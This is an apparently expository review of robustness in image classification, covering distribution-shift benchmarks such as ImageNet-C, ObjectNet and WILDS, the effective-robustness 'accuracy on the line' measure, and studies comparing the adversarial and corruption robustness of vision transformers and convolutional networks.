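- Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of tortoises, which people mostly photograph on land, and sea turtles, which they mostly photograph in the sea. A tortoise in the sea is still a tortoise.
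- Label shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x\mid y)$. A wildlife camera moves to a forest with fewer foxes, but the foxes look the same.
- Concept shift changes $p(y\mid x)$, so the same picture gets a different label. One team of annotators labels a photo of a dog with a ball "dog", and another labels it "tennis ball".

A model that had learned the true $p(y\mid x)$ for every possible image would not need to change under covariate shift. Real models learn it only for images like those in their training data, where a sea background is good evidence of a turtle. Label shift can change the best answer even though each class looks the same as before. Suppose a blurred shape is twice as common in photos of foxes as in photos of dogs. The shape is a fox 67% of the time if the two animals are equally common, but only 18% of the time if one animal in ten is a fox. Concept shift is the worst case, because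 some of what the model correctly learned is now wrong and the old data cannot reveal the change.

The 2025 study *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* also counts images of classes outside the training set as a distribution shift, which it calls semantic shift. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can't label these images correctly, so researchers test whether it can flag them as unknown. The standard accuracy tests derived from ImageNet use only classes on the classifier's list and mostly measure robustness to covariate shift.

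### Computed changes and new photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if the test uses only unmodified images. A synthetic test compares the same photo with and without the change, so the cause of an error is clear. In a natural test, many things usually differ at once, but a deployed model might encounter the same differences.

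| Test | Images | How the builders made it | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 75 versions of each test photo | Applied computed corruptions | Image quality |
| Stylized-ImageNet | One version of each photo | Replaced textures with painting styles | Texture |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | Searched the web for sketches | Colour and texture |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | Collected art, toys and other renditions | Style |
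| ObjectNet | 50,000 | Had people photograph objects at home | Background, rotation, viewpoint |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | Repeated ImageNet's own collection process | Nothing on purpose |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | Kept photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Difficulty for one model |
| WILDS | Ten datasets | Split real data by hospital, camera, region and so on | Place, time, equipment |

### Corruption error

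Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from 15 corruptions, each at five severities. They include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. Some corruptions hide an object far more than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the harshest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

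$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. Its results on individual corruptions ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for a blur that imitates frosted glass.

A model can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on every image, corrupted or not. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error on clean photos first:

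$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean photos and ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9%. Suppose a corruption raises these error rates to 80% and 61%, averaged over the five severities (invented figures). ResNet-50's corruption error is then 61/80, or 76%, but its relative corruption error is (61 − 23.9)/(80 − 43.5), or 102%. ResNet-50 still classifies more corrupted photos correctly than AlexNet, but it has lost slightly more accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a similar pattern across corruptions, with mean corruption error (mCE) improving greatly from AlexNet to ResNet and relative mCE not improving at all.

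Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, because the test is meant to measure how models handle unfamiliar ones. Training images collected from the web probably include many of the 15 anyway, so a later test, LAION-C, uses more unusual distortions.

### Texture, style and pose

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photo in the style of a random painting. This mostly preserves outlines but replaces textures such as fur or metal with brushwork. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary photos and 16.4% on the restyled ones. The same design trained on the restyled images reached 79.0%, so they do contain enough information to recognise the objects. To check that texture was no longer enough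 to identify the objects, Geirhos and colleagues used a network that can only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It reached 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on the restyled version.

A separate test used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either object, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

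ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R remove familiar textures by using found images instead of computationally altered photos. To build ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, limited the results to black-and-white images, and deleted the wrong ones. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly. ImageNet's original annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected such images for ImageNet-R, along with origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on photos to 63.9% on these renditions.

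ResNet-50's 7.9% error is for the 200 classes that ImageNet-R covers. Its error over all 1,000 classes is 23.9%, because there are more wrong classes to choose from and many are closely related to the correct one. Comparing the 63.9% error on ImageNet-R with 23.9% would therefore understate the loss of accuracy by 16 percentage points. Careful studies avoid this by comparing accuracy on the same classes.

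Photographers tend to show chairs upright, from the front and in a room. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided these habits by telling paid workers what to photograph in their homes and how. Software randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, then showed the worker on their phone how to hold the object. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of 95,824 photos, covering 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet's own photos, even though the objects are mostly centred and unobstructed. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that the controls are incomplete, because the objects are all household items small enough to move, some kinds come mostly in certain colours, and some are hard to balance at odd angles.

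### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

Models can lose accuracy even when nobody intends a shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht et al. (2019) repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's test set as closely as they could. They took photos uploaded in a similar period to the same website, Flickr, and showed them in grids of 48 to paid workers, who received nearly the original instructions. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, ImageNetV2, than on the original.

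With 10,000 photos, chance could explain about one point of the gap. Overfitting was another possible explanation, because researchers had tuned their models against the same test set for almost ten years. If the models had come to fit its particular photos, the latest ones, which had been through the most tuning, should have gained less on the new photos than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more.

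Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were a little harder, and traced this to how they had chosen among correctly labelled photos. They knew what share of workers had identified each photo as an example of its class. On a test set with an average share of 73%, close to the original's 71%, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. It fell by 3.2 points when the average share was 85%, and rose by 2.1 when it was 93%. The choice of photos therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. Engstrom and colleagues later found a statistical bias in how these shares had been matched to the original's and put the corrected drop at about 3.6 points, so the 11 to 14 points are a poor estimate of what models lose on truly equivalent photos.

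### Hospitals, camera traps and satellites

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets, six of them made of images, in which the shift comes from how people use the models. Every example belongs to a domain $d$, such as a hospital or a camera, with its own distribution $P_d$. Training and test data are different mixtures of these:

$$P^{\mathrm{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\mathrm{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\mathrm{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\mathrm{test}}P_d .$$

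In domain generalisation, the training data include none of the test domains. For example, a tumour detector is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, the training data include all the test domains but in different proportions, and the usual score is accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. The satellite dataset FMoW combines both shifts. Its test images come from later years than its training images, and the score is accuracy on the region where the model does worst. One model labelled land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, and the lower figure was its score.

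Koh and colleagues built WILDS only from datasets on which standard models lose a lot of accuracy. They left out several candidates, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, because the shift did not appreciably lower accuracy. WILDS is therefore suited to comparing remedies, but not to estimating how often a change of place or equipment lowers accuracy. In a dataset of shop fronts from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the effect depended on what changed. Models trained on North American street photos from 2019 made roughly twice as many errors on photos from France, but changing only the camera or the year made little difference.

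### The accuracy line

ImageNetV2 also revealed a regularity that nobody had designed into it. When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new photos against its accuracy on the old ones, the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}}-20.2\%.$$

Taori and colleagues looked for such lines, which relate accuracy on the original test set to accuracy under shift, in 204 ImageNet models. Among the 78 models with standard training, original accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several datasets and found equally tight lines for satellite images and synthetic fog. Neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods such as nearest neighbours.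 Longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

These later studies fit the line on a logit or probit scale, because a line fitted to plain percentages can predict impossible values. The formula above, for example, predicts a negative accuracy for any model below 18%. The logit scale replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. The probit scale similarly replaces $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

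Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on it works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

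On the probit scale, this accuracy is $(s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$, a linear function of $s$. Accuracy on a second test set is also linear in $s$, so the two accuracies are linearly related on that scale. Recht and colleagues present this explanation as an illustration, not as the true cause. Still, a tight line implies that a single number per model is enough to predict both accuracies.

The line can also help estimate accuracy when the shifted images have no labels, as is often the case. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels, tend to lie on a line with nearly the same slope.

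### Effective and relative robustness

Since a more accurate model usually does better on shifted images as well, a high score there is weak evidence of robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how far a model lies above the line. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be its original accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ the function that gives the line's prediction. The effective robustness of model $f$ is

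$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose the fitted line subtracts 0.6 on the logit scale. A model with 75% original accuracy has a logit of $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.50, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 62.2% under shift. If the model actually scores 70%, its effective robustness is 7.8 percentage points. For a model with 90% original accuracy, the same line predicts 83.2%. The size of the drop alone is a poor measure of robustness because a model on the line loses 12.8 points if it starts at 75% but 6.8 if it starts at 90%.

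A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Suppose a developer made the 75% model by applying a special training method to a network that had scored 85% on the original test and lay exactly on the line. The line puts that first network at 75.7% under the shift. The new method gained 7.8 points of effective robustness, but the developer now gets 70% on shifted images where the old network got 75.7%. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness,

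$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

where $f'$ is the model after the intervention and $f$ the model before it. Here it is −5.7 points. They count an intervention as useful only if both measures are positive.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) instead defines effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted test set divided by accuracy on the original one. By that definition, a model on the illustrative line with 75% original accuracy would score 0.83 and one with 90% would score 0.92, although neither is above the line. The ratio increases with original accuracy along this line, an effect the original definition was meant to exclude, so figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

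### When the line is the wrong yardstick

Effective robustness has a clear meaning only if the models trained on the same distribution and their accuracies form a stable line. Miller and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified case that helps explain why. Images of two classes form two round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by a factor $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

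$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights fixed in advance, so moving the clouds that way affects all classifiers about equally little. Random pixel noise hardly changes a linear classifier's score for the same reason.

The argument fails if a model's training data contained information about the shift, which can happen whenever the model learned from something other than the shared training set. Miller and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet and applied them, with no further training, to CIFAR-10 and a replication of it. These models formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two datasets. They look robust relative to the usual line, partly because they were not trained on CIFAR-10 and so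 lacked the other models' advantage on it. The same problem arises with CLIP, because its effective robustness depends on which dataset is treated as the original.

Training on other data does not always move a model off the line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, the models fell back onto the usual line, but ImageNet models fine-tuned on wildlife photos stayed on a separate line. The amount of data does not determine effective robustness either. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) stresses that a larger training set from the same distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged. Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and another trained on 300 million images from a different source was 0.23 points below it.

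Sometimes the two accuracies do not follow a line. On the tumour slides from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The theorem also assumes that the shift does not change the shape of the clouds, and Miller and colleagues checked this with noise on CIFAR-10. The linear fit was poor ($R^2=0.44$) for ordinary Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, but good ($R^2=0.93$) for noise with the same correlations between pixels as real photos. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that the models that do best on the original test do worst after the shift. In such cases, distance from the fitted line means very little, and it is better to report the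 two accuracies themselves.

### ImageNet-A and the errors of one model

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photos that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photos and ran two versions of the network on them. They discarded every photo that either version classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct class a probability above 15%, leaving 8,925. After thinning out the most common misclassifications, they had 1,452 photos, from which they picked 80 clear ones by hand. People label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The photos are unaltered, so despite the paper's title, they contain no adversarial perturbations.

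DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photos, scored about 2%, so CNNs clearly share many weaknesses. But the score is hard to interpret as robustness, because the filtered set contains only photos that ResNet-50 misclassified. Two models could each misclassify 20% of the candidate photos, as ResNet-50 does, and still get opposite scores. A model that errs on exactly the same photos as ResNet-50 would score 0% on the filtered set, while one that errs only on other photos would score 100%. The scores differ only because of how much each model's errors overlap with ResNet-50's.

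This selection also means that a single line does not describe how ImageNet-A accuracy varies with ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is chance for 200 classes. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50. On the steeper line, a half-point error in a model's ImageNet accuracy changes its predicted ImageNet-A accuracy by at least four points. Effective robustness on ImageNet-A is therefore much less certain than on ImageNetV2, where the same error changes the prediction by about half a point.

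## Whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks

Several papers from 2021 reported that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, but later experiments support only narrower versions of the claim. A fair comparison needs networks of similar size, training that suits both designs, and a strong attack. It also has to specify the kind of robustness, since the network that is more robust to attacks can be less robust to blurred photos.

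### The early case for transformers

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on public models, using 1,000 ImageNet photos. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, ViT-S/16 classified 48.1% of them correctly, while the best of nine CNNs managed 21.6%. At a budget of 0.01, no model got more than 0.1% right. Some of the results at 0.001 were:

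| Model | First step | Self-attention | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 16-pixel patches | Yes | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16-pixel patches | Yes | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 16-pixel patches | No | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | ResNet layers | Yes | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 4-pixel patches | No | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 |
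| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolution | No | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| Swin-S/4 | 4-pixel patches | Yes, within windows | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of attack. Under PGD, the Swin transformer seems almost as robust as MLP-Mixer, but under AutoAttack it is 27 points behind.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 steps in pixel value in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered photo would round the change away. The test therefore gives some evidence of how close photos are to being labeled differently, but little about attacks that someone could carry out with an image file.

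The models also differed in size and training. ViT-S/16 had 49 million parameters and was trained on 14 million images before ImageNet, while ResNet50-32x4d had 25 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet alone. Shao and colleagues defended their use of public models by arguing that a single shared training recipe could favour one design. They also found that extra data did not help CNNs. A ResNet-50 with 940 million additional training images scored 8.1%. The training method did matter for ViT-B/16, which scored 59.8% when trained to keep its loss low under small changes to its weights, 20 points more than the ordinary version.

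Patch size fits the ranking better than self-attention does. Every model that began with plain 16-pixel patches scored at least 34.5%, and no other model scored above 27.7%. Self-attention fits poorly because MLP-Mixer, which doesn't use it, beat every CNN, while Swin, which does, scored below six of the nine CNNs. The models also differ in training, so this comparison only suggests that patch size matters.

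Because attacks can miss perturbations, Shao and colleagues also compared provable bounds. They used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to a photo many times and takes the most common label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.32. At a radius of 0.5, the provable accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. These bounds apply to the whole system, which includes a learned denoiser in front of the classifier. With the denoiser, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of noisy photos correctly and ResNet-50 only 47.8%, so the transformer's lead may mostly reflect how well it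 handles denoised photos.

Researchers on both sides of the later debate cite another early study, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) by Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues. Some cite it for the finding that transformers withstand distribution shift much better than CNNs when pretrained on enough data, while others cite it as evidence that the two designs are about equally vulnerable. Both readings can be right if the advantage depends on the training data.

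### Fine detail and the frequency explanation

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the image, while high-frequency patterns alternate over a few pixels, as in edges and fine texture. Shao and colleagues proposed that CNNs rely more than vision transformers do on high-frequency patterns that correlate with the labels in training data but mean little to people. An attacker can alter such patterns with very small pixel changes.

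One experiment compared a vision transformer with a convolutional network by making adversarial perturbations with PGD, removing either their high or their low frequencies, and adding what was left to photos. With only the high frequencies of a perturbation of budget 0.01, ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% of photos correctly and ResNet50-32x4d 3.3%. With only the low frequencies, the ViT scored 55.8% and the ResNet 59.0%, so the ViT was more robust only to the high-frequency perturbations. Putting ResNet layers in front of the ViT raised its accuracy on unperturbed photos but cut its score on the high-frequency test to 7.3%.

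The low-frequency half of this test was weak. The low-pass filter kept about 2% of the frequency components, compared with 73% for the high-pass filter. The filtering also came after the attack, so the attack had not searched for the most damaging low-frequency changes.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, ran such a search. A Fourier transform gives each wave pattern a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Their attack can change the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases, and it looks for the altered image $X'$ that minimises

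$$\lambda\, L_2(X',X)-\mathrm{CE}(f(X'),y).$$

The first term keeps $X'$ close to the original $X$. The second raises the cross-entropy loss of the classifier $f$ on the correct label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Kim and colleagues then compared attacks that degraded the images equally.

Changing pixels was the most effective attack on ResNets, while changing phases was the most effective on ViTs and Swin. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed on most images, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but less robust to phase changes. The phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies against ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies against transformers. Restricting it to high frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 but made it the least effective attack against ViT-B.

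Another experiment combined the phases of one photo with the magnitudes of another. ViT-B predicted the class of the photo that supplied the phases 33.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. A ViT's output therefore depends much more on how the wave patterns line up than a ResNet's does, so an attacker can also disturb that alignment.

These results support the frequency explanation but weaken the conclusion that transformers are more robust in general. Pixel attacks such as PGD tend to produce high-frequency noise, which CNNs are vulnerable to. This evidence is also limited because the models were again public ones with different training, although Kim and colleagues saw similar trends among models trained only on ImageNet. In addition, for the faintest perturbations, the ViTs were about as robust to phase changes as the ResNets.

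### Two networks of equal size and accuracy

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained and compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million and a training recipe designed for ImageNet alone. After 100 epochs (passes through ImageNet), ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.9% and DeiT-S had 76.8%.

Without adversarial training, DeiT-S scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, with 22.1% against 17.8%. Both scored 0% at the standard budget of 4/255. Shao and colleagues had measured 43.1% at the 0.001 budget for a public version of DeiT-S that had also learned from a CNN's outputs. The test photos differed, but the gap between the two DeiT-S results suggests that training can matter more than the choice between these two designs.

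Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on perturbed images with a budget of 4/255. DeiT-S still did better until they changed only the ResNet's activation function, which is applied to the numbers passed between layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,x)$, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers normally use GELU, which outputs $x\,\Phi(x)$ and has a slope that changes smoothly. Bai and colleagues attribute ReLU's weakness in adversarial training to its sudden change of slope.

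| Network after adversarial training | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Switching to GELU gained 9.1 points and closed the entire difference, so self-attention was not needed to explain the gap. The near-perfect tie is partly luck, since chance could shift each figure by a few tenths of a point even with 50,000 test photos.

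Bai and colleagues looked for the parts of each network's training recipe that the other could use. Giving both networks an identical recipe would not have been a fairer test, because DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD when trained with the ResNet's recipe, and adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with the transformer's optimiser.

A separate attack pasted four textured patches onto each photo, covering up to 10% of it. Unlike some later patch attacks, it was not designed to exploit self-attention. Without adversarial training, the transformer DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the altered photos correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But the transformer's apparent resistance to patches came from its training data, which had been augmented with CutMix, a method that pastes a piece of one training photo into another and mixes their labels. With CutMix, ResNet-50 rose to 49.1%, and with a second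 augmentation method, RandAug, it reached 52.4%.

### The lead that remained under distribution shift

The same approach did not close the gap on shifted images. Bai and colleagues tried several optimisers, learning-rate schedules and kinds of augmentation on ResNet-50, then compared the best combination with DeiT-S. Lower corruption error is better, and the other two columns show accuracy.

| Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
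|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

ImageNet-A is a poor test for comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-50, because it includes only photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. DeiT-S did better on the other two tests, which do not have that bias.

Bai and colleagues also trained each network to imitate the other's outputs. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S had a corruption error of 54.2, above its teacher's 48.0. A DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3, below its teacher's 55.6. They concluded that the transformer's advantage came from its architecture, and credited designs like self-attention.

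Longer training made DeiT-S more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photos too, so Bai and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, which is about twice its size. After 300 epochs, clean accuracy was 79.9% for DeiT-S and 80.2% for ResNet-101. DeiT-S still had a corruption error 3.0 points lower and scored 3.2 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet, so its lead did not come from higher accuracy on clean photos.

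### Why RobustART reached a different ranking

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 existing network designs in their RobustART benchmark and reported almost the reverse. In their tests, transformers were stronger against attacks, and CNNs were stronger on corrupted photos. The two studies defined a fair comparison differently.

| | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
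| Main aim | Match size and clean accuracy | Give all designs the same simple augmentation |
| Training length | 100 epochs, with a check at 300 | 100 epochs |
| Transformer's augmentation | RandAug, Mixup and CutMix | Crops, flips and colour changes |
| Example pair | DeiT-S and ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 |
| Clean accuracies | 76.8% and 76.9% | 66.7% and 76.3% |

Transformers need strong augmentation when they train on ImageNet alone, so the shared recipe put them at a disadvantage. Tang and colleagues score models on ImageNet-C by subtracting the corruption error from 100. With the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 and ResNet-50 scored 41.4. When they trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, it scored 41.5, about the same as ResNet-50, although it has more than three times as many parameters.

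On the same scale, Bai and colleagues report 42.1 for ResNet-50 and 52.0 for DeiT-S. Their ResNet figure is close to Tang and colleagues', but the transformer results differ. Even with the better recipe, Tang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of only 75.1%, below that of the much smaller DeiT-S. Their result on natural noise therefore reflects undertraining more than the transformer design.

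Augmentation also helps explain the difference under attack. Tang and colleagues found that augmentation usually improves robustness to natural noise but lowers robustness to attacks. Under the worst of several attacks with the smallest budgets, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3 after simple training and 18.7 after the better recipe. A comparison with little augmentation therefore favours transformers under attack but puts them at a disadvantage on corrupted photos.

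Their attack score also differs from ordinary robust accuracy. One of their models has a score of 75.8 but a clean accuracy of 74.7%, which is possible only if the score leaves out photos that the model misclassified before the attack. This favors less accurate models. ViT-B/16's score of 22.3 means that it classified about 15% of all photos correctly under attack. WideResNet-101, a large CNN, scored 9.6, so it classified at most 9.6% of all photos correctly and still ranks below ViT-B/16.

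The transformers' lead under attack was again limited to tiny perturbations. DeiT models beat ResNeXt CNNs under PGD at 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255. ViT-B/16 scored zero at the largest perturbation budgets. The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* also traces early claims about transformer robustness to unfair comparisons between large, extensively pre-trained transformers and smaller CNNs.

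### Convolutional networks with transformer parts

If the transformer's architecture explains its lead under distribution shift, some part of that architecture should help a CNN too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested this with networks of about the same computational cost as DeiT-S. They trained all of them with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and used no self-attention. They made three changes to their CNNs:

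- They replaced the first layers with a single step that cuts the image into 16-pixel patches.
- They enlarged the convolution filters from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11, so each layer combined information from a wider area.
- They kept only one activation layer and one normalisation layer in each block, where a ResNet has three of each.

The patches alone raised one CNN's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0% and cut its corruption error from 50.1 to 44.3. Its clean accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5%, so the gain did not come from better classification of ordinary photos. With all three changes, each of the four CNN designs beat DeiT-S on every shift test. The results for the strongest were:

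| Network | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Redesigned CNN | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

This contradicts the earlier conclusion that self-attention is the key to robustness, and two of the researchers worked on both papers. Architecture affects robustness, as Bai and colleagues found, but the components responsible also improve robustness in a CNN.

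The experiment is weaker evidence that CNNs are better, because Wang and colleagues chose filter sizes and layer positions using the same four tests as in the final comparison, while DeiT-S was not tuned this way. They also ran no adversarial attacks, so the gains may not carry over to adversarial robustness.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training usually uses one norm, but an attacker may use another. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 images with $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, then attacked the trained models under three norms. "Worst case" is the share of images that a model classified correctly under every attack.

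| Network | $L_\infty$ (AutoAttack) | $L_2$ (PGD) | $L_1$ (PGD) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| ViT | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| PVTv2, a transformer with several patch scales | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |

The ResNet did best under the norm it had trained against and much worse under the others. However, whether a model is a transformer or a CNN is only a rough guide to its robustness. VGG, an older CNN, scored 25.3% in the worst case, slightly more than Swin, and CvT, a transformer that includes convolutions, had the lowest score of all 20 models, at 8.8%. On full ImageNet, the gap between ViT and ResNet was smaller, with ViT scoring 24.8% and ResNet 20.1%.

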